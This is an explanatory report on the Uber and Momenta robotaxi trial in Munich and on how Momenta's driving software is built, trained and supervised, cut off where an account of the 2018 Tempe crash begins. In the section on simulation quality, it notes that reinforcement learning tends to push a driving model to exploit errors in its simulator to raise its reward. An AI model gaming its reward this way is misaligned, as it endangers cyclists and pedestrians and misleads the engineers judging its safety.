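# The Uber and Momenta robotaxi trial in Munich

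## What started in Munich and how a ride works

On 18 November 2026, the American ride-hailing company Uber and the Chinese software company Momenta opened a robotaxi trial in Munich to some of Uber's customers. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers order for a trip. The cars run in the north of the city, in an area that includes the neighbourhoods around the Olympiapark, the site of the 1972 Summer Olympics. Passengers order free rides through the Uber app. A trained safety driver, whom the companies call a "safety operator", sits in the car on every trip, watches the system and takes control if needed.

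The fullest account of these terms is the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Autonomes Fahren*, a launch-day report by the German news agency dpa. *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich* (Monika, 2026), from the Chinese car-industry news service Gasgoo, describes the trial as passengers' first chance to get self-driving rides through the Uber app in Germany. This claim applies only to the Uber app, as Munich's public transport company had begun carrying selected test passengers in a self-driving bus on route 178 in the same month. Both articles rely on Uber and Momenta's announcements, and neither contains a first-hand description of a ride.

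### Level 2, Level 4 and the person in the car

Momenta is testing the Munich cars as Level 4 vehicles. The engineering association SAE International defines the levels, which run from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a human could).

Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a human must watch the road and is responsible. For example, a commuter on the Mittlerer Ring, a ring road in Munich, might use such a system to stay in lane and keep a distance from the lorry ahead. If the lane markings run out at a building site and the car drifts towards the barrier, the commuter has to notice and steer. If the car hits the barrier because the commuter was reading messages, the commuter is at fault.

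At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a defined area and under defined conditions, and needs no human to take over there. heise online's *First in Munich* (September 2025) likewise refers to "certain zones" and "certain conditions" in its definition. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane while a Level 4 robotaxi is carrying a passenger across a few city districts, the car has to wait, go round the van or come to a safe stop without relying on anyone on board to take over. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs cars like this in San Francisco and several other American cities.

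A Level 4 car may drive itself only on the streets in its operating area. A car that can handle Level 4 driving around the Olympiapark doesn't count as Level 4 in Augsburg, or even in the south of Munich, until its makers extend the area. Limits on weather, time of day or speed can be just as restrictive.

The Level 4 cars in Munich still need a safety driver because their driving system is being tested. Level 4 describes what the system is designed to do, not how well it does it or who sits in the car during a test. Engineers learn how well a system drives by testing it in real traffic, and until they have enough evidence, the safety driver guards against faults they have not yet found. The cars run under a test permit from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the German federal authority that approves vehicles and road tests. Such a permit allows trials on public roads only under supervision.

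To a passenger, a supervised Level 4 ride looks much like a ride in a Level 2 car, with the steering wheel turning by itself while a person watches the road. But a Level 2 system is designed to need a driver at all times, whereas the developers of a Level 4 system hope to remove the safety driver one day. A passenger cannot judge from a smooth trip how close they are to doing so, because the passenger does not see what the car would have done without the safety driver.

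### From the agreement of May 2025 to the first customers

Uber runs an app that connects passengers with drivers. It started in 2010 and had counted more than 64 billion trips by September 2025. In the Munich trial, Uber supplies the app and the customers, and Momenta supplies the self-driving technology. Uber also has a separate self-driving project in the city with the company Autobrains and the chipmaker Nvidia.

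Momenta, founded in 2016, has headquarters in Beijing and Suzhou. It sells Level 2 driver assistance to carmakers while developing robotaxis, which it calls a "two-leg strategy". Momenta counted 400,000 customers' cars on the road with its assistance software in September 2025 and, by November 2026, more than 1.4 million from manufacturers such as Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volkswagen. It also had robotaxi experience from China when it came to Munich.

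On 2 May 2025, Uber and Momenta announced an agreement to bring self-driving cars to the Uber platform in markets outside the United States and China. Their joint statement, *Uber and Momenta Announce Strategic Agreement for Robotaxi Deployment* (Momenta, 2025), did not name a city. The companies planned the first deployment for Europe at the beginning of 2026, with safety operators on board. Supervised rides like those in Munich were therefore the plan from the start.

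The companies named Munich as the city on 8 September 2025, in the week of its IAA motor show. *Uber and Momenta Announce Testing to Begin in Munich in 2026* (Momenta, 2025) attributes the choice to the city's engineering heritage, car industry and openness to innovation. Much of this is courtesy to the host city. The statement's more concrete reason is that Momenta already worked with Mercedes-Benz and Munich-based BMW. The companies also said they aimed to expand to other European cities.

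In May the companies had promised a "deployment" at the beginning of 2026, but in September they were more cautious and promised Level 4 tests at some point that year. On the same day as the September statement, China Daily's *Momenta, Uber to launch robotaxis in Munich from 2026* (2025) reported that commercial operations would begin in 2026. The companies' statement contained no such promise for Munich, and the service that opened in November 2026 is a free trial.

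Momenta received its test permit from the KBA in July 2026. The permit covers Level 4 tests in city traffic anywhere in Germany, and Momenta says no Chinese company had obtained one before. The July date comes from *Uber und Momenta starten Robotaxi-Pilot in München* (Schock, 2026), an article on a German consumer-technology site that relays a report by CnEVPost, a news site about Chinese electric cars. Schock's article agrees with dpa's on the main terms, but it is weaker evidence where the two differ, because Schock used AI tools for research and writing and took the launch details from that single report.

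The trial opened to customers on 18 November, about four months after the permit and about ten months late by the May 2025 plan. The launch coverage contains no explanation for the delay. The permit date accounts for part of it, because Momenta could hardly carry passengers in Level 4 test cars on German streets before the KBA had allowed the tests. It is not known when Momenta applied or how long the KBA took.

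### A ride, step by step

A customer starts by joining an interest list in the Uber app. Uber opened the list on the day of the launch. Joining it does not guarantee a ride.

According to Schock, access opens in phases, and only customers who have registered and been selected can get a self-driving car. Neither company has publicly explained how customers are selected. It could be by where they live, how often they travel in the north of the city, when they registered, or by lot. The method would affect what Uber can learn about its customers from the trial. People who volunteer to ride in a robotaxi are probably more comfortable with the idea than the average passenger, and selecting among those volunteers could introduce another bias.

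A selected customer then books a ride as usual, and the app may assign a self-driving car. The ride must be within the operating area and booked as UberX (the standard service), Electric (battery-powered cars) or Comfort (roomier cars). The coverage mentions no separate button for robotaxis.

It is unclear whether the app assigns passengers a self-driving vehicle or asks them first. Monika writes that a passenger "may be matched" with one, which suggests an assignment, while Schock writes that a passenger may get the option of a self-driving ride, which suggests a choice. If the app does ask, a passenger who declines would presumably get a human driver at the normal fare, like everyone outside the trial. No launch report covers what happens after a refusal, whether the wait for a human driver then starts again, or whether refusing affects later offers.

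It is also unclear when customers could first ride. According to a 9:05 a.m. version of the dpa report, printed in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, selected users can get a self-driving car "künftig" (in future). A version from shortly before 1 p.m., *Robotaxis* (Dernbach, 2026), omits "künftig" and says selected customers can ride along for the first time. The cars were already driving in the north of Munich by then. The safest reading is that registration opened on 18 November and the trial became available to customers in principle that day. The first free trip with an ordinary customer may have taken place then or later.

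If the passenger gets a self-driving car, it picks them up at a fixed point, whereas a normal Uber driver comes to the door or near it. The passenger may have to walk to the pickup point, and from the drop-off point to the destination. Fixed points make testing easier because the developers can choose in advance where the car will stop. Finding a place to stop in a dense city is difficult even for human drivers. dpa writes that the arrangement applies "currently still", which suggests that the companies want to drop it later.

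During the trip, the system drives and the safety driver steps in if something goes wrong. This is called a takeover, and the safety driver then drives until the system can resume. The passenger gets out at another fixed point and pays nothing for the ride.

Because drop-offs are restricted to fixed points, the app presumably sends a human driver instead of a self-driving car for trips beyond the operating area, such as to Munich Airport, about 30 kilometres north-east of the centre. A safety driver could in theory switch the system off at the edge of the area and drive the rest of the way by hand, but there is no sign of this in the launch coverage, and Momenta would learn little about its software from it. It is also unclear what happens if a passenger changes the destination during the ride.

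### What remains undisclosed

Reports differ on the size of the operating area. Monika writes that it covers "much of northern Munich". 隽宁 and 晓风 (2026) describe it as most of the north in *德国Uber平台Robotaxi首秀，Momenta联合Uber开启试运营*, a Chinese report of the joint announcement. 钛媒体, a Chinese technology outlet, describes it as part of the north in a short notice, *Momenta联合Uber在德国慕尼黑启动Robotaxi试运营*. All of them name the Olympiapark and no other landmark. These descriptions are too vague for a resident of Moosach or Milbertshofen, two districts close to the park, to tell whether a car would stop nearby.

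The launch coverage also leaves out the following facts, which count as undisclosed until Uber or Momenta publishes them:

- The car model. In May 2025 Momenta's chief executive, Xudong Cao, spoke of robotaxi technology on "a mass-production vehicle platform", so it is probably an adapted series car. The make is open.
- The number of cars. Without it nobody can estimate a selected customer's chance of getting one. Five cars and fifty cars would make for very different trials.
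- The days and hours of service, and the weather in which the cars stay parked. The trial opened at the start of a Munich winter, so rules for snow, ice and early darkness would tell a good deal about what the system can do.
- The top speed. Munich's main roads mostly allow 50 kilometres per hour and many side streets 30, and a car that may not exceed 30 would have to avoid the main roads or hold up the traffic on them.
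- The exact boundary of the operating area, and the number and location of the stops.
- How many people have registered, how many the companies have selected, and by what criteria.
- Who may come along: whether a selected customer can bring friends or children, and whether the cars take wheelchairs.
- Where the safety driver sits. The driver's seat is the natural assumption, but dpa places the person only "in the car".
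- How long the trial will run, what a ride will cost afterwards, and when the safety driver is to leave the car.

Schock looked for a later price and a timetable for driverless rides, meaning rides with no safety driver on board, but found neither. Waymo plans to open a regular driverless service in Munich at the end of 2027. That date may change, as the history of the Uber and Momenta trial shows, but outsiders can check whether Waymo meets it.

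The companies have announced that they want to gradually admit more passengers and to extend the trial to other parts of Munich, as far as regulations allow. They have not given dates or figures for the expansion.

### What the companies want from the trial

Christoph Weigler, who heads Uber in Germany, described the trial as the start of a new phase in which human-driven and self-driving cars can operate side by side on Uber's platform. Samarth Kejriwal, another Uber manager, called it an important step towards a platform that arranges both kinds of ride. Neither presented the trial as a way to replace human drivers in Munich, which it could not do at this stage.

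The course of a ride fits Weigler's description fairly well. The self-driving cars sit inside three existing Uber categories rather than a separate robotaxi service with its own button and queue, and the app chooses between them and human drivers for each booking. Much of the test for Uber therefore has little to do with driving: whether passengers accept the car the app finds for them, whether they put up with the walk to a fixed stop, and whether a mixed fleet can serve a district without long waits. Because the rides are free, the trial is a poor test of what people would pay. Some passengers who put up with a walk and a wait for a free trip would not do so at the normal fare.

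Shuo Xie, the general manager of Momenta's robotaxi business, said that the company's approach, which it calls "physical AI", aims at software that understands the road as well as perceiving it, and that every kilometre driven in Munich contributes to this. In practical terms, the trial gives Momenta experience with German streets. Xie also praised Germany's strict, safety-first regulation as one of the world's benchmarks for autonomous driving. Momenta has an interest in saying so, because permission from a strict regulator carries more weight in the next country than permission from a lenient one. So far, however, Momenta only has permission to test under supervision.

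How much the Munich trial improves Momenta's software will depend on how far the cars drive and how varied the driving is. A few cars driving between the same stops in dry daylight would soon stop encountering new situations, while a larger fleet that also drove at night and in snow would keep encountering them. The companies have not announced a target distance.

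## How Momenta's software drives the car

According to Momenta, one large neural network turns sensor data into a driving path, a safety layer checks the path, and recordings from customers' cars supply much of the training data. Momenta has published very little about the cars in Munich and has not disclosed their sensors, software version or backup parts. Other robotaxi developers' practices give an idea of what a Level 4 car needs on some of these points.

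### From the sensors to the steering wheel

Most robotaxis combine cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras provide colour images that software can use to read signs, traffic lights and lane markings, but they do not measure distance directly and work poorly in darkness and glare. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. It works in fog and rain but gives a coarse picture. Lidar scans the surroundings with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, usually accurate to a few centimetres. It costs more than a camera, and snowflakes or spray can scatter the pulses.

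In slides for the NDS Association, an industry group for navigation maps, Momenta (2021) listed twelve cameras, five radars and one lidar for its robotaxis. The lidar was the only addition to the sensors used in Mpilot, the driver assistance system that Momenta sells to carmakers. By the end of 2025, the company no longer mentioned a difference. *Mercedes-Benz, Momenta and Lumo Launch Luxury Robotaxi Fleet in Abu Dhabi* (Momenta, 2025) describes a single sensor suite for Level 2 and Level 4.

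Uber and Momenta have not disclosed whether the Munich cars have lidar. In S&P Global's undated interview *Momenta's insights on ADAS and robo-taxi development*, analyst Owen Chen asked Momenta's co-founder Huan Sun how the company balances camera-only driving against lidar. Sun answered with the advantages of mass-produced vehicles and shared software and did not mention lidar. Volkswagen's self-driving subsidiary MOIA is more open about its sensors. Its web page *Safety by Design* lists lidars, radars and cameras and gives driving at night as one reason for combining them.

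The sensor data go into an end-to-end model, a single neural network trained to turn them into a driving path. Older systems split this job among several programs. The first found objects, the next predicted how they would move, and another chose a path, often using hand-written rules. Each program passed on only a short description, such as "cyclist, 12 metres away, 20 kilometres per hour", and dropped details like the cyclist's glance over the shoulder. In an end-to-end model, such details can still influence the path.

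Cost is another reason for the change. Motional, an American robotaxi developer, writes that it turned to large driving models because most self-driving systems, though they already used deep learning, could not scale up cheaply. Momenta's version reached customers in March 2025 in the Bozhi 3X, an SUV from a Toyota joint venture in China. *GTMC x Momenta* (Momenta, 2025) describes the software as a "one-stage" model that combines perception, planning and decision-making.

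In a typical design, the network outputs a path as a series of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds, and it computes a new path several times a second. A conventional control program converts the path into a steering angle and a driving or braking force, and an electric motor turns the steering. Momenta has not published how far ahead its model plans or how often it updates the path.

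Momenta's passenger-car software also works without high-definition maps, which record every lane and kerb to within centimetres. Momenta's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) presents this "Map-Free approach" as an advantage for the company's delivery vans. A car without such a map can start in a new district without a survey, and it does not rely on outdated data at a building site. But it has less to fall back on when snow hides the lane markings. Momenta does not state in the filing whether its robotaxis use detailed maps.

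### The safety layer and the backup parts

Engineers cannot easily find out why an end-to-end model produced a certain path. Sun told S&P Global that Momenta builds in "interpretability mechanisms" that let engineers trace the model's decisions, and that a library of driving scenes lets them compare versions in the same situation. These comparisons show whether a new version drives better in a given scene, but not what it will do in scenes outside the library.

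Momenta therefore surrounds the model with what Sun calls a "safety guardrail", a layer that monitors the model's output while the car is driving and enforces the traffic rules. Sun does not describe how it works. Such layers usually use hand-written checks for whether the planned path touches the expected position of another road user, crosses a stop line at a red light, or needs harder braking than the tyres can deliver. If a path fails a check, the layer typically picks another or brakes.

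Such a layer is vulnerable to errors in the information it receives. If it uses the same detection results as the driving model, it can't account for a pedestrian missing from those results and can approve a dangerous path. A separate detection system, perhaps with its own sensor, would reduce this risk. Momenta has not said whether its layer has such a system.

Momenta's descriptions of its software are also somewhat at odds. At the launch of its latest model, the company said the model understands the laws of motion instead of relying on "rule-matching". But the guardrail exists because a learned model can break rules, and Sun presented it to carmakers as a safety feature. Both descriptions can be true if the model does nearly all the driving and the rules only limit it. Momenta has not published how often the guardrail is triggered, which would show how well that division works.

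Sun describes backup hardware for Momenta's Level 3 design in case a part fails. At Level 3, which falls between the two levels in the Munich trial, the driver may look away but must take over on request. The design has two main computers and two smaller control chips, with independent power supplies so that one blown fuse cannot switch off everything. For Level 4, Sun promises only that there will be redundancy in hardware and software. The robotaxi presumably has at least as much backup as the Level 3 car, because nobody in a driverless car can take over, but Momenta has not published the layout.

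The steering and brakes also need backups, and MOIA's vehicles have redundant versions of both. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes similar backups in the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV that Lucid and its partners are preparing for robotaxi service. Its steering has redundant angle and torque sensors and monitors itself continuously.

If the main computer in such a car stops responding, the second one typically takes over within a fraction of a second and brings the car to a safe stop. The second computer does not protect against software mistakes, because both will misjudge the same scene if they run the same model. Different standards cover these risks, and Sun names three that Momenta follows: ISO 26262 for failing parts, ISO 21448 for dangers that arise even when every part works, and ISO/PAS 8800 for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In the Munich trial,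 the safety driver is a further backup against both computer failures and software mistakes.

### An illustration: a right turn across a cycle path

The following example is invented, and its numbers don't come from Momenta. A robotaxi near the Olympiapark is about to turn right at a green light. A cyclist is riding in the same direction at 20 kilometres per hour, on a cycle path to the right of the car's lane, behind a row of parked cars. The cyclist is 22 metres from the point where the car will cross the path, and both will reach it in four seconds. German law gives the cyclist priority.

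The right-side cameras capture the cyclist between two parked cars, then a van blocks their view for a second. Radar may also measure the cyclist's speed, although the parked cars produce strong reflections too. Many driving models process images from the last few seconds together with the newest one, so the cyclist can still affect the car's planned path while hidden. On a good path, the car stops before the cycle path, lets the cyclist pass and then completes the turn.

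If the model instead produces a path that turns without slowing down, the safety layer compares this path with the cyclist's expected position and brakes because the car and the cyclist would reach the same spot at the same time. If neither the model nor the safety layer has detected the cyclist, the safety driver has to brake.

If the main computer failed in the middle of the turn, an immediate stop would leave the car across the cycle path, and cyclists would swerve round it into the road. The backup computer should therefore be able to finish the turn and stop past the junction.

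### How Momenta trains the model

Training begins with recordings of human drivers. Engineers show the network what the sensors recorded, let it compute a path and compare this with the path the human actually drove. They then adjust the network to make the difference smaller, and repeat this many millions of times. The method is called imitation learning, and its standard objective is to minimise

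L(θ) = E[‖f(x; θ) − y‖²]

x is the sensor data, y is the human's path, and f(x; θ) is the network's path. θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, of which there can be billions. The double bars denote the distance between the two paths, and E is the average over all recordings. Momenta has not published its own formula.

In April 2025, according to China Daily, chief executive Xudong Cao still counted imitation learning among the reasons why global carmakers chose Momenta. A known weakness of imitation is that recordings of good drivers rarely show how to get back from the edge of the lane, because good drivers stay near the middle. If the network makes a small error, the car ends up in a position that the training data do not cover, and the next error is likely to be larger. Crashes are also rare in the recordings, so the network has few examples of how to avoid one.

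The second step is to pick out unusual scenes, because most driving is monotonous and another million kilometres on an empty motorway would add little. Common triggers for saving a scene are sudden braking, a driver taking control, or a large gap between the driver's path and the one the software would have chosen. NVIDIA's product page *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles* recommends "the right data, not just more data". Momenta's Chinese competitor Pony.ai claims to have automated part of the search. *Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0* (2026) describes software that identifies its own weaknesses and directs the collection of new data at them.

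Momenta calls its selected scenes "Golden Data". In August 2025, *Momenta R6 Flywheel Big Model* (Momenta, 2025) reported 70 million clips from more than 3 billion kilometres. By the end of June 2026, Momenta had over 100 million clips from over 13 billion kilometres. The distance had more than quadrupled, while the number of clips had risen by less than half. Momenta may have become more selective, or the cars may increasingly be recording scenes that it already has. Momenta has not published its selection criteria or the length of a clip.

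The third step is to build a world model, a neural network that also learns from recordings but predicts the next moments of a traffic scene instead of the driver's path. Cao compares this with language models, which learn by predicting the next word. A useful world model must also respond to the car's own behaviour, which a recording cannot do because it contains only what happened. In the right-turn example, the simulated cyclist should ride on if the robotaxi slows down, and brake or swerve if the car pushes ahead.

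Reinforcement learning is the last step. The driving model now steers a simulated car through scenes that the world model generates, and a program gives points for good driving and deducts them for bad. The model tries different paths, and training strengthens those that score well. *Momenta R7: The Physical AI Era Begins* (Momenta, 2026) describes tens of millions of such runs and calls the change a move from "Imitation" to "Imagination". The standard objective is to maximise

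J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the points for each successive moment of the drive. γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count a little less than earlier ones. E is the average over many simulated drives, and θ again stands for the network's adjustable numbers. J(θ) is the average score of a given version of the network.

The choice of points determines how the car drives. Suppose a developer deducts 1 point for every second of delay and 10,000 points for hitting a cyclist, and turning ahead of the cyclist saves five seconds. Ignoring γ, training would favour the risky turn whenever the chance of a collision was below 5 in 10,000, or one in 2,000. This would be disastrous in a city with thousands of such turns a day. Deducting 10 million points for a collision lowers that threshold to one in 2 million, but a car with very high penalties may hesitate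 at every junction and hold up traffic. Momenta has not disclosed its points, and a passenger could not work them out from a few rides.

### How good is the simulation?

The results of this method depend on the accuracy of the world model. If simulated cyclists always brake in time, reinforcement learning will produce a car that drives as if real cyclists always will too. Training tends to push the software toward exploiting such errors, because doing so increases its reward.

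In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain that world models that learn only from images struggle to infer exactly how a vehicle is moving, and that their internal picture of the scene may be geometrically inconsistent. This makes long predictions unreliable, since each predicted moment builds on the one before. To address this, they build the vehicle's motion explicitly into the model and add spatial training tasks. They studied world models in general and did not test Momenta's.

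Momenta claims in its half-year filing that evaluations in its simulation are basically consistent with the results of road tests, but it has not published the comparison. Agreement is also harder to check for the one-in-ten-thousand events that Momenta wants the simulation for, because road tests contain few of them.

Momenta's figure for its progress is hard to use for the same reason. The company says its internal tests show that the latest model is up to about 25 times better than its predecessor "in certain safety scenarios", but it names neither the scenarios nor the original error rate. A drop from 25 failures in 100 attempts to one would be a 25-fold improvement, but the car would still be unfit to drive alone.

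### Which model generation drives in Munich

Momenta's R6 model, which first went into a Buick saloon in August 2025, added reinforcement learning to the end-to-end design. In March 2026 Momenta announced the R7 in *Momenta's R7 World Model Is Coming Soon* (Momenta, 2026), which describes it as a world model on top of reinforcement learning. The R6 had already trained in a simulation made from real driving data, so the difference between the two models is smaller than it may seem. The R7's simulation uses a learned world model to respond to the car's behaviour.

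Momenta has not disclosed which of these versions the Munich cars use. It did name the version for the Abu Dhabi robotaxis, which were to run on the R6. In June 2026, Gasgoo's *Momenta Secures Permit for High-Level Autonomous Driving Demonstration in Another New City!* reported that Level 4 cars were already using the R7. But the same article listed Munich among the cities with a running robotaxi service, although Momenta did not have a test permit for Germany until a month later and the first customers could not register until five months later. Its wording is therefore too imprecise to show which version the Munich cars use.

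The later half-year filing is better evidence, because a company answers to investors for such statements. In it, Momenta said it planned to put the R7 into customers' cars from the third quarter of 2026 and gradually into robotaxis "within the year". It also announced its first mass-produced robotaxi, equipped with the R7, for the fourth quarter. The Munich trial opened in the middle of that quarter, so its cars may have the R7, but the timetable is also consistent with the R6.

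Momenta's launch dates also need some caution. In April 2026, the company said the R7 had entered mass production. A month later, the Audi E7X went on sale in China as one of the first models with the R7. But according to Momenta's *A Legend Reborn* (2026), buyers would get the R7's functions through a software update in the second half of the year. The mass-produced robotaxi had been due in 2025, China Daily reported at the time.

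### One software base for customers' cars and robotaxis

Momenta wants to use the same core software in Level 2 cars and Level 4 robotaxis. It uses recordings from customers' cars to improve the model, then puts the improved model in both. The robotaxis also have backup hardware and whatever else driverless operation requires. According to KrASIA's *Momenta makes public debut in Hong Kong, puts physical AI in spotlight*, advances in the robotaxis also benefit the cars on sale. Carmakers pay for the software, and their customers do the driving that produces the recordings. In its 2021 slides, Momenta put the cost of these data at zero.

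The number of equipped cars grew from 400,000 in September 2025 to more than 1.4 million by November 2026. Momenta counted more than 800,000 in April 2026 and celebrated the millionth, an IM LS8, at its stock market debut in July, according to *Momenta Debuts on HKEX* (Momenta, 2026). The growth since July fits the pace the company gave in April, when it said adding 100,000 cars could take less than 40 days.

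A fleet of this size can gather data on rare events that no test in Munich could gather in a reasonable time. For example, if a mattress fell off a lorry directly ahead once in every 10 million kilometres, this would happen about 1,300 times over 13 billion kilometres. Fifty robotaxis that each drove 200 kilometres a day would take almost three years, on average, to encounter it once.

Customers' cars can supply data on many of the events a robotaxi must handle, such as cars cutting in, pedestrians stepping out between parked vehicles, objects on the road, and drivers running red lights. Nobody has to stage these events, and they happen in real light and weather. Near misses are especially valuable because they show how people avoid collisions.

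Momenta's kilometre total grew by about 10 billion between August 2025 and June 2026, while the fleet grew from roughly 400,000 cars to a million. That is around 14,000 kilometres per car in ten months, about as much as a private car drives altogether in that time. If Momenta counted kilometres the same way on both dates, the totals must include a great deal of driving that people did themselves, with the assistance switched off. Recordings of such driving are suitable for imitation learning and world models, but they are not evidence of how reliably the software drives.

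When a driver supervising the assistance intervenes, the recording doesn't show what the software would have done. In the right-turn example, an attentive driver would brake as soon as the car seemed too fast, so the recording would show a braking car and an unharmed cyclist. The software might have braked half a second later, or not at all. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulation without the driver's intervention, but the result then depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves. The trial's own data has the same gap when the safety drivers in Munich intervene.

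Drivers also choose where to use the assistance. Someone who distrusts it at a confusing junction will switch it off beforehand, so the system collects the least data from its own driving where it drives worst, even though a robotaxi has to drive through every junction on its route.

Some of a robotaxi's tasks rarely arise in a customer's car because a human handles them. The robotaxi must find a place to stop where a passenger can get out without opening the door into a cyclist. It must follow a police officer's hand signals, make room for an ambulance and stay put after a collision. It also has no driver to close a door that a passenger leaves open. Recordings of humans in such situations help, but Momenta must teach and test most of these tasks on robotaxis.

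The shared software gives Momenta a good start on ordinary driving and a large collection of unusual scenes. It does not reduce the work of proving that the car can drive without a human, because a Level 2 system can rely on its driver to correct its mistakes. Momenta's robotaxi tests in China, where it holds permits for driverless operation in Shanghai and Suzhou, provide more direct evidence on that question than the million cars do.

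### What the software has to learn for Germany

Most of the training data come from China. According to Momenta's half-year filing, carmakers have exported cars with its software to ten countries and regions, seven of which it names. People drive on the left in five of the seven (Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Thailand and the United Kingdom) and on the right in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Norway is therefore the only European country among them with the same side of the road as Germany. Sun also told S&P Global that Europe's rules for advanced driver assistance in cities were still being developed. Momenta can therefore expect European customers to provide few recordings of its software driving through a city like Munich.

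Sun says that regional teams adapt the software through local data training and calibration. Momenta has its European headquarters in Böblingen, near Stuttgart, and an office in Munich. In *Momenta Receives Germany-Wide L4 Testing Approval from the KBA* (Momenta, 2026), Cao says that every test kilometre in Germany improves all of the company's products. The trial therefore also helps Momenta prepare the driver assistance it wants to sell in the European Union.

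Some of what the software learned in China will carry over. Munich taxi drivers also encounter sudden lane changes, pedestrians hidden between vehicles and left turns across oncoming traffic in an ordinary shift, although Momenta describes these situations as "unique to China". Other skills will go unused. Momenta advertises that the R6 passes smoothly through motorway toll stations, but Germany has none for cars.

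Sun gives the example of overtaking, which drivers must do on the left on European motorways, while lane use in China is more fluid. The rule matters less in the Munich trial than it would on the autobahn, because German law lets cars on city streets with several marked lanes in one direction choose their lane freely and drive faster on the right than on the left. The software has to distinguish these streets from motorways.

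Chinese law generally lets drivers turn right at a red light if they do not hinder anyone. In Germany, they may do so only where a sign with a green arrow permits it, and only after a full stop. Engineers can quickly add the German rule to the safety layer. But if the driving model still produces right turns that follow the Chinese rule, the layer will have to stop the car repeatedly and the ride will be jerky, so the model itself needs to be trained on German examples.

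Signs are difficult mainly because of the small plates beneath them, which can restrict a speed limit to wet roads ("bei Nässe") or school days, or open a one-way street to cyclists in the opposite direction. Many side streets have no priority signs, so the software has to infer from their absence that it must give way to traffic from the right.

Momenta's experience in China is useful for handling cyclists but could mislead its model. Chinese cities are full of electric scooters and bicycles, which often ride to the right of the cars, so Momenta's recordings must contain an enormous number of right turns across their path. A Munich cyclist with a green light often expects turning cars to wait and keeps going. If scooter riders in the recordings more often slow down or steer round the car, the model could wrongly predict that the cyclist will too. Drivers in German towns must also leave at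 least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist, which on a narrow street can mean staying behind for several minutes.

Trams running in the middle of traffic are rare in China. They cannot swerve, they need a long distance to brake, and in Germany cars normally overtake them on the right. At some stops passengers step straight onto the road, and drivers may pass only at walking pace or must wait. A model trained on few examples of trams might treat one at a stop as a large stationary vehicle and try to drive around it. Moosach, which may be in the operating area, has a tram line.

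Snow covers lane markings and the edge of the cycle path. Ploughs pile it up at the kerb, which narrows the lane, and cyclists move onto the road. Slush can cover a camera, and the braking distance on packed snow is several times that on dry asphalt. Shanghai and Suzhou rarely have lasting snow and Abu Dhabi has none, so Momenta's robotaxis have had little chance to drive in it. Recordings from northern China and Norway can help the software recognise snowy roads, but they help less with braking, which depends on the particular car's weight, tyres and brakes. Level 4 also allows Momenta to exclude snow from the conditions in which its cars drive themselves, so it could leave them parked on snowy days.

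## The safety driver and the evidence needed to do without one

The safety driver in a Munich robotaxi has to notice the software's mistakes and correct them before anyone gets hurt. To remove the driver, Momenta has to show that the software makes dangerous mistakes very rarely. Both tasks are hard when such mistakes are rare, because people get worse at spotting something that almost never happens, and a small fleet needs years of driving to show how rare it is.

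### The job in Munich

The test permit requires Momenta to supervise the cars, but the companies have published little about how the safety drivers do it. 隽宁 and 晓风 write that the drivers have professional training, without describing its content or length. The market analyst Blanchard expected them to sit in the driver's seat, but wrote this 14 months before the launch, in *Can Uber Momenta Robotaxis Jump-Start Europe's Driverless Future?* (2025). The driver's seat is still the most likely place, because in an ordinary series car it is the only one with a steering wheel and pedals, and a safety driver anywhere else would need extra controls. Some Chinese developers have moved the safety driver to the passenger seat, with a button to stop the car, as a step towards driverless operation.

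The launch coverage also leaves out when the safety drivers should step in, and they have little time to decide. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers almost 14 metres a second. If a safety driver needs a second and a half to recognise a danger and hit the brake, the car travels 21 metres before it starts to slow down, and then about 13 more before it stops on dry asphalt. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the safety driver can wait less than half a second for the software to brake and still stop the car in time.

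A cautious safety driver will often take over before it is clear that the software has made a mistake. This protects pedestrians but gives the engineers less data. Telling drivers to wait longer would produce better data at a higher risk. Every developer has to settle this trade-off, and passengers in Munich do not know how Momenta has settled it.

### Why attention fades

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this kind of work in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed submarines on their screens. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each of the next three. When Mackworth let people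 rest every other half-hour, the decline largely disappeared.

Mackworth's participants had something to report every two and a half minutes on average. A safety driver may wait much longer, although traffic is more interesting than a dial, which should help. If a robotaxi made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres and drove 200 kilometres a day, its safety driver would wait an average of 50 working days for each one. Better software makes the wait longer and the job harder.

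After a long wait without a failure, people also come to expect the car to cope. Trent Victor, then at Volvo, and colleagues tested this effect in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They had 76 people follow another vehicle round a test track for about half an hour, in cars that steered and kept their distance almost perfectly. The vehicle ahead then swerved to reveal a dummy car or a large bag, and the automated car did not brake. Twenty-one participants (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

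The researchers had told the participants about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Many still waited for the car to react because it had always reacted before. The experiment shows that a person can watch the road and still be unready to brake. But the participants were ordinary drivers, and a trained safety driver who knows that the software is a prototype should do better, so the 28% figure is not an estimate for Munich.

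### The fatal crash in Tempe

Uber developed self-driving cars itself until 2020. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a converted Volvo SUV, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

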